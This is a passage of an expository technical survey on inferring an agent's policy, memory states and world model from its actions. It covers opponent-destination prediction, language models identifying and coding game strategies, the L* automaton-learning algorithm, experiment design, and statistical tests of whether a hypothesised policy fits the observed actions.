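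The agents in these tests used the same ten policies as in training, so the results don't show how well LIAM performs with an unfamiliar agent. LIAM also depends on the other agent's actions affecting what the player observes. Otherwise, z can only represent an average of the training agents.

### Predicting where an opponent is heading

A player may not need to know an opponent's whole policy. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027, released October 2026) trained a network to predict only the opponent's next destination.

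Two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. They can't see through walls or beyond a radius of either two or five cells. A sparse map has seven pieces of food scattered behind walls, and a dense map has five close together in the centre. Both maps are symmetric, so equally good players would each collect an average of 3.5 pieces on the sparse map and 2.5 on the dense one. Petran and Edelkamp call this average the symmetric game value.

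The network takes up to 50 of the player's past observations and produces a heatmap of the probability that the opponent is heading for each cell. Its training labels are assigned in hindsight. If the opponent eats at steps 12 and 20, steps 1 to 12 are labeled with the location of the first meal and steps 13 to 20 with the location of the second. Steps after the last meal are labeled with the opponent's final position. The labels use the opponent's true position even when the player couldn't see it, but the player never receives this information during play.

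A second network takes the heatmap and the player's observations as input and outputs the player's moves. Petran and Edelkamp first trained the heatmap network on games between scripted players. Without this pretraining, the early heatmaps were little better than noise, and the second network learned to ignore them permanently.

They compared this player with a baseline that had no heatmap. Both trained against an opponent that goes to the nearest food unless it estimates that the player is closer. Some versions updated their estimates using the reward from one step. Others used the rewards from three steps, which makes it easier to connect a move with food eaten later.

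With three-step learning on the sparse map, the player with the heatmap reached 95% of the symmetric game value at the shorter range of vision and 99.9% at the longer one, while the baseline reached 77% to 88%. The player with the heatmap never collapsed, but with one-step learning, one of the baseline's three runs at the shorter range did, and all three at the longer range ended at 37% to 46%.

The heatmap might help the player during the game, or it might only have made training more stable. To separate these effects, Petran and Edelkamp blanked it out after training. The table shows how much more food the player collected than the baseline on the sparse map:

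| Opponent | Vision | Three-step learning | Same, heatmap blank | One-step learning | Same, heatmap blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the nearest food (used in training) | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Goes to the nearest food (used in training) | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Picks food at random | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Picks food at random | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
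| Tracks the player | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracks the player | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

The one-step results at the shorter range leave out the baseline run that collapsed.

After three-step learning, blanking the heatmap removed the whole advantage in five of the six cases, so the heatmap's predictions had mainly helped the player during play. After one-step learning, some of the advantage always remained, so the heatmap had also helped during training.

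The tracking opponent sees the whole map and races to the food nearest the player. After three-step learning, the heatmap gave no clear advantage against it. Petran and Edelkamp explain that an ordinary opponent's destination is new information to the player, whereas a tracker's destination depends on the player's own position, which the player already knows. The gains against the tracker after one-step learning mostly remained when the heatmap was blanked, so they came from better training.

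On the dense map, both players reached 96% to 101% of the game value after three-step learning. A player that loses one piece of food there can quickly find another, so predicting the opponent helps little.

The blanking test is an imperfect separation because the player had never seen a blank heatmap before, and the unfamiliar input may explain why it often did worse than the baseline. Each setting also had only three runs. The heatmap summarises past observations that the baseline doesn't have, so part of its value may come from memory. When both players also had a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the heatmap's average advantage against the training opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 pieces at the longer range and from 0.90 to 0.60 at the shorter one. Predicting the opponent's destination therefore seems most useful when the player can see very little.

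### Language models reading transcripts

Language models also learn to predict sequences from many different sources, so they might infer a policy from a transcript without special training. In the rock-paper-scissors games described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that the best language models beat more complex opponents than people did. But a model can win without being able to describe its opponent's strategy.

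In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven models read transcripts of 100 to 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and picked each player's strategy from a list of 19. Sixteen of the strategies use fixed probabilities for each move, and the other three respond to the opponent's last move, for instance by copying it.

Choosing the strategy with the highest likelihood gave the right answer every time. The language models made many mistakes, and longer transcripts usually made them less accurate. As transcripts grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 87% to 66% on the fixed strategies and from 70% to 42% on the responsive ones. GPT-5 did better, but the share of responsive strategies it recognised still fell from 92% to 80%. More data should make a Bayesian observer more accurate, so these models were not reliably doing anything equivalent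 to Bayes' rule. They are all older than GPT-6. A model that could run code could presumably calculate the likelihoods.

The researchers also asked four of the models to continue the games in the same style. In 42% of the 282 cases where a model had misidentified a strategy, its simulated moves still had almost exactly the right overall frequencies. Checking only overall frequencies would also fail to distinguish doorkeeper A from doorkeeper B.

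A language model may also fail to report or use information that it has. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play repeated games against opponents with fixed strategies. They trained a linear model to estimate the opponent's strategy from each language model's internal activity, and its estimates were more accurate than the language model's stated estimates. The best response to the linear model's estimates would have earned more than the language model's own play in about 95% of games.

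This doesn't prove that the language models inferred the opponent's strategy, because in these games the strategy is close to a count of the opponent's past moves, and a linear model that read the moves directly did nearly as well. A separate test measured how the internal estimates changed when the opponent could be one of two types. The changes followed Bayes' rule fairly well at first, but by the tenth round their correlation with the correct changes had fallen by more than half.

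### Language models writing policies as programs

Another approach leaves the probability calculation to ordinary software. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ROTE, a method in which a language model reads a record and writes many Python programs that might explain it. These programs are then the candidates in a Bayes mixture.

Each program predicts one action, which receives probability 1 − ε, and the other actions split the remaining ε equally. With six actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 to the likelihood and a wrong one contributes 0.02. A program that gets 18 of 20 actions right is therefore 45³, or about 91,000, times as likely to have produced the record as one that gets 15 right. However, the weighting can't help if the language model never proposes a program close to the true policy.

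Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid where agents walk around and move coloured blocks. The next table shows how often each method correctly predicted actions several steps ahead, using the best of three small language models. A random guess would be right 17% of the time.

| Method | Scripted agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% |
| Asking the language model for the next action | 34% | 18% |
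| Inferring goals and beliefs with a language model | 20% | 16% |

ROTE predicted a person's next action about as accurately as human observers did. It did better than they did on some repetitive routines, such as walking up and down, but worse on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Without further evidence, its programs also predicted the same agents' actions in a new grid more accurately than the other methods did.

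*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 75 hidden programs, some more than 400 lines long, that play five different games. Twelve language models watched each program play, wrote their own versions of it, and revised them over five rounds. The score measures how far the copy's actions are from the original's in the same situations. Similar actions earn partial credit, so if the original poker program bets 100 chips, a copy that bets 90 scores better than one that folds.

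GPT-5 closed 72% of the initial distance and gpt-oss-120b, the weakest model, closed 34%. The models could also design opponents to draw out informative behaviour, but this barely helped GPT-5, whose average distance was 0.15 with these opponents and 0.16 without them. GPT-5.5 reduced the distance to 0.08 when it had better software tools and more time to reason.

Repeated revision also worked better for GPT-5 than a version of ROTE's approach, which had an average distance of 0.23. That version used only five candidate programs and one round of observations, so the comparison doesn't show that Bayesian weighting is worse in general.

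These scores count the best of the five rounds, but the final program was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of the targets, depending on the model. In 44% of its runs, Grok-4.1-fast produced at least one program that failed during evaluation. Language models that used the copies to plan against the original program still won more often than those with no information about it, though less often than those that had its code.

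Rahmani and colleagues note that behaviour may not be enough to recover the original program. An observer who can inspect the agent itself has an advantage. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave a language model the weights of small networks that play a repeated game (1,218 weights per network). In 62 of 66 replies, the model recovered a state machine that matched the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves, including sequences that might never occur in play.

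## Probing the agent and testing the inferred policy

An observer who can choose the agent's inputs can create histories missing from the record. For example, policies A and C differ only after two rings in a row. If the bell rings one time in ten, an observer who only listens will wait 110 steps on average for the first double ring, while one who can press the bell needs two steps. The cautious imitator described earlier asks questions, but only about the situation it is already in.

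### Learning a controller by asking questions

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton exactly from two kinds of query. Suppose a doorkeeper never randomises, silently counts rings, and opens the door on every third one. The observer knows the possible inputs and actions but nothing about the count.

- **Output question:** the observer returns the doorkeeper to the start, plays a chosen sequence of rings and silences, and notes the last action. Angluin's term is "membership query".
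- **Equivalence question:** the observer proposes a complete controller. The reply is either "yes" or a counterexample, which is an input sequence for which the proposed controller and the doorkeeper act differently.

The observer records the answers in an observation table. Each row is a sequence of inputs, each column is a continuation, and each cell holds the doorkeeper's action at the end of the combined sequence. If two rows have different cells, their sequences must leave the doorkeeper in different memory states.

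Some rows are main rows, which supply the memory states of the proposed controller. The others extend a main row by one input and supply the transitions. Before proposing a controller, the observer needs the table to be closed and consistent. It is closed if every extended row matches some main row, and consistent if any two main rows that match still match after the same extra input.

For this doorkeeper, the algorithm runs as follows:

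1. The only main row is the empty sequence, and the columns are "ring" and "silence". The doorkeeper waits in every cell, so the observer proposes a controller with one memory state that never opens the door.
2. This is wrong, and the counterexample is three rings.
3. The observer adds one, two and three rings as main rows. The rows for no rings and one ring match, but they stop matching after one more ring, so the table is inconsistent. Adding the column "ring, ring" separates them.
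4. The table is now closed and consistent, with three different main rows. The observer proposes a controller with three memory states, which is correct.

These are the final main rows:

| Inputs so far | Then a ring | Then silence | Then two rings | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Waits | Waits | Waits | 0 |
| One ring | Waits | Waits | Opens | 1 |
| Two rings | Opens | Waits | Waits | 2 |
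| Three rings | Waits | Waits | Waits | 0 |

Five extended rows complete the table. The observer sees every action during a run, so ten runs are enough to fill all 27 cells. This layout closely follows *Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines* (2024), which describes L* for machines that respond to every input.

The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, gives the cost of a version that uses counterexamples more economically. For an automaton with m states and k possible inputs, and counterexamples of at most n steps, the observer needs at most

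m equivalence questions

m² × (1 + k) + m × log₂ n output questions

With 42 states, two inputs and counterexamples of up to 100 steps, this comes to about 5,600 output questions. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed record is NP-hard because the record may lack the continuation that would separate two histories. An observer who can ask questions can try that continuation.

### When nobody can confirm the answer

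Equivalence questions are hard to answer in practice because nobody has the true controller to compare with the proposed one. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) explains that researchers approximate them by systematic testing. Tests can miss a difference. For example, if a doorkeeper opens only after 20 rings in a row, a random sequence of 20 inputs will reveal this about once in a million tries. If the true controller may have d more memory states than the proposed one, testers must in the worst case try every sequence of d inputs to be sure of finding any difference.

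*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that L\* always finishes if the answers are consistent and the counterexamples are genuine, and that its result never has more states than the smallest correct automaton. Incomplete testing can therefore make the observer miss memory states but not invent them. The method is still useful on real software, and the paper cites work in which learned automata revealed security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

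### Random agents and agents without a reset

If the agent randomises, the observer must repeat each question to estimate the probability that goes in each cell, then decide whether two rows differ by more than chance would explain. About ten repetitions of each question are usually enough to distinguish an opening rate of 0.6 from one of 0.1, but distinguishing 0.6 from 0.5 takes nearly 400.

The observer also loses control of the history, because it chooses the inputs but not the actions. For example, the earlier doorkeeper remembers a waiting caller and opens with probability 0.6 at each step. For the observer to learn what this doorkeeper does after a caller has waited for three steps, the doorkeeper must not open for three steps in a row, which happens in only 6% of runs. Versions of L* exist for systems that respond at random, and Murjani and Patel point to tools that replace equivalence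 questions with statistical tests.

L* also needs to start each question from the same memory state. This is easy with a program that the observer can restart, but a person can't forget the previous question. Sometimes the observer can steer the agent back instead. The doorkeeper who counts to three returns to zero whenever the door opens, so the observer can ring until it opens. No sequence of actions can reset a doorkeeper who stops answering forever after five rings in a row. Once the observer has tried five rings, it can't test this doorkeeper's earlier behaviour any further.

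### Why visiting every state is not enough

Murjani and Patel show that a record can be insufficient even if it covers every memory state, in environments whose responses depend on history through a finite automaton.

Their example has two actions, "wait" and "run". The first observation is a cue, left or right. In one model, the environment stores the cue, and running reveals it again. In the other, running gives left or right at random. Waiting gives a random observation in both models.

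An agent that always waits spends half its time in each of the first model's two memory states, "the cue was left" and "the cue was right". But it never runs, so the two models are observationally equivalent under its policy. Running once could distinguish them, since a left cue followed by "right" would rule out the first model.

Murjani and Patel also give a way to check for this problem before collecting data. Their method runs the two models side by side on the same history and tracks the pair of memory states they are in. For each pair that the agent's policy can reach, it checks whether the policy ever takes an action for which the models predict different observations. If it never does, no amount of data from that policy will separate the models. Otherwise, the method returns the shortest experiment that will separate them. The results agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs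 of models they tried. The method compares only two specified models, so it can't show that a record identifies one model among all possible models.

These results concern environments, but the same argument should apply to policies, with the roles of actions and observations swapped, though Murjani and Patel don't prove this. Policy C needs two memory states, "the last input was a ring" and "the last input was silence". If the bell needs a step to recharge, the doorkeeper often enters both states but never hears a ring while in the first. Only a ring in that state would distinguish C from A.

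The transfer assumes that the record is complete and that the history fully determines the doorkeeper's memory, so it doesn't cover an observer who can't hear the bell or a doorkeeper who forgets at random. It also assumes that the environment responds only to the doorkeeper's actions, as in the first section.

### Planning an experiment

A natural way to choose an input is by its expected information gain, which is how much it should reduce the observer's uncertainty on average. Suppose A and C have even odds, which is one bit of uncertainty. As we saw, a double ring has a 0.45 probability of ruling out C and otherwise makes the odds 10 to 1 in its favour, which leaves 0.44 bits. The expected gain is

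1 − 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.76 bits

But if the last input was silence, a single ring has no expected gain, because A and C respond to it in the same way. Another silence has no expected gain either. An observer who plans only one step ahead therefore has no reason to ring, and may never reach the second ring.

Murjani and Patel found the same problem in all four of their test environments, where the first step never had any expected gain. Planning one step at a time reliably found an informative experiment in only two of them. Searching all sequences of the necessary length worked in all four, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with length.

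Random exploration did about as well as a designed experiment in those four small environments, so careful planning isn't always worth the effort. But in a corridor where the informative action came at the eighth step, five designed runs typically gave odds of about 1,000 to 1, while five random runs gave almost no evidence. These results may be relevant to RevengeBench, where being able to design opponents barely helped GPT-5.

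### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Some agents, such as robots that follow instructions, accept goals as inputs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can recover the dynamics of such an agent's environment just by giving it goals and watching what it chooses.

Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door with probability 0.7, and the observer wants to learn this number. It offers the robot a choice of two goals:

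- Press the left button, then have the door open on at most k of the next 20 pushes.
- Press the right button, then have the door open on more than k of them.

If k is 13, the first goal has probability 0.39 and the second 0.61, so a capable robot presses the right button. If k is 14, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42, so it presses the left one. The switch at 14 out of 20 suggests a probability of about 0.7. The observer needs to see only the first button press, not the door.

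The theorem covers agents that achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, for goals with up to n steps in sequence. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.07. The theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the full state of a finite environment, in which every state can be reached from every other.

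Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. However, an agent that is competent only at goals about the next step can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the dynamics.

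If the agent acts competently according to its own, possibly wrong, model of the environment, the same questions recover that model instead. This is useful for goal-based inference, since earlier methods had to infer an agent's beliefs by watching it pursue a single goal. It also shows why the limits proved by Bellot and colleagues apply only to an observer who can't set the agent's goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that randomise and can't see the full state. The extension requires the agent to succeed with more than half of the best possible probability. Otherwise the agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin, and the observer would learn nothing from its choice.

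An agent can reveal the dynamics of a world it can barely see. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so after the first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. It only needs to calculate which goal it is more likely to meet that way. It may even meet a goal without knowing it, because the goals refer to true states that it can't observe. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the dynamics at all. So the theorem shows that the agent's choices encode certain probabilities, which is a much weaker result than showing that it uses a model of the world to plan.

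### Agents trained to be readable

A designer can also make an agent's state easier to infer from its actions. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (Enriquez Fernandez and Bird, 2026) simulates an aircraft that must stay near a target. The observer knows the aircraft's policy and dynamics but sees only its steering commands, and must infer its position and velocity from them. An aircraft circling the target at a constant bank angle gives the same command everywhere on the circle, so its commands don't reveal where it is.

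The researchers trained a second policy with an extra reward for making the observer's estimates accurate. Over 14,500 simulated flights, the average position error at the end fell from 274 metres to 12. Much of this improvement came from flights where the observer completely lost track of the aircraft under the original policy. Without those flights, the original policy's average error was 22 metres. The second policy did almost as well at the original task, scoring 79.1 at the 80th percentile compared with 80.1. This approach requires a cooperative agent, and it reveals the agent's state to an observer who already knows the policy.

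### A confident posterior can be wrong

After inferring a policy, the observer should check it, because a posterior only ranks the candidates against each other. Suppose the doorkeeper really opens after 80% of rings and 20% of silences, but the observer considers only A and B, with even odds. In a typical 100 steps, the doorkeeper takes the action that A makes more likely 80 times and the other action 20 times. The odds in favour of A are

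(0.9⁸⁰ × 0.1²⁰) / 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.8 million to 1

The posterior probability of A is 0.9999996, but the same record is strong evidence that A is wrong. If A were true, we would expect about ten exceptions, with a standard deviation of three, and the chance of 20 or more would be only 0.2%.

More data makes the conflict worse. After 1,000 steps with the same proportions, the odds in favour of A are about 10⁶⁴ to 1, while the number of exceptions is more than ten standard deviations too high.

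### Prediction and calibration

One check is to set aside part of the record and measure how well the inferred policy predicts it. A common score is the average surprise, −log₂ of the probability that the policy gave to each action. Lower is better, but a random agent can't be predicted perfectly, so the observer should compare the score with the best achievable one. For the doorkeeper above, the scores are:

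| Policy | Expected score if the policy is true | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 bits | 0.79 bits |
| B | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| True policy | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |

A predicts better than B, but not as well as it would if it were the true policy. It falls short of the best achievable score by 0.06 bits per step. The observer doesn't know the true policy, but can estimate the best score by fitting a more flexible model, such as a table or a recurrent network. If the flexible model predicts the held-out steps clearly better, the inferred policy fails to capture some pattern in the agent's actions.

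An inferred policy can have a good average score and still be wrong in memory states that the agent rarely enters, or on histories that the held-out steps don't contain. The weighted divergence between controllers likewise gives little weight to errors in rarely entered memory states.

The observer can also check calibration. On steps where the forecast probability of opening is 0.9, the door should open about 90% of the time. Here it opens 80% of the time, so A is overconfident. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall if the bell rings half the time. The observer has to check rings and silences separately to find that this forecast is wrong for both.

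Accurate estimates can also be badly calibrated. In one example flight under each policy, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird checked how often the observer's error was within one standard deviation, as the observer had calculated it. With normally distributed errors, this should happen about 68% of the time, but it happened 17% to 26% of the time under the ordinary policy and 25% to 33% under the readable one. Training the aircraft to be readable made the observer more accurate, but the observer still greatly underestimated its own error.

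### Testing whether a candidate fits at all

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test for a single hypothesised policy, without any alternatives to compare it with. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Use the hypothesised policy to simulate many alternative sets of actions for the histories in the record.
2. Give the real and simulated actions a score that measures how well they fit the hypothesis.
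3. Reject the hypothesis if the real score would be very unusual among the simulated ones.

One of their scores divides the probability of each action by that of the most probable action, then averages the results. Under policy A, an expected action scores 1 and an exception scores 0.11. The 100-step record above scores 0.82, while simulated records average 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.027. The test would reject A, even though A's posterior probability is close to 1.

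The first experiments applied the test to agents that choose among 2, 10 or 20 actions with randomly generated probabilities. The test was often close to 100% accurate, both at keeping correct hypotheses and at rejecting wrong ones. A score based only on how often the agent took each action did very badly at rejecting wrong hypotheses, because all these agents have similar action frequencies in the long run.

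The user has to supply the scores, and a poor choice can leave a wrong hypothesis undetected. Suppose the doorkeeper follows A and the observer tests hypothesis B. B gives both actions probability 0.5, so every action gets the highest possible value on two of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's three scores. The third compares overall action frequencies, which also match if the bell rings half the time. In that case, none of the three scores can reject B, however long the record. A score that treats rings and silences separately would reject it quickly.

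The test was less reliable with agents that adapt to the other player. It usually kept correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. Some of these agents follow decision trees based on the other player's past moves. Ordinary play may reach only a few branches of a tree, so mistakes about the remaining branches go undetected.

When the other player moved at random instead, the test became much more accurate, especially for decision trees. It still failed to reject many wrong hypotheses about agents controlled by neural networks. Random moves may not probe these agents well enough, and some of the networks have such similar action probabilities that telling them apart would take far more data.
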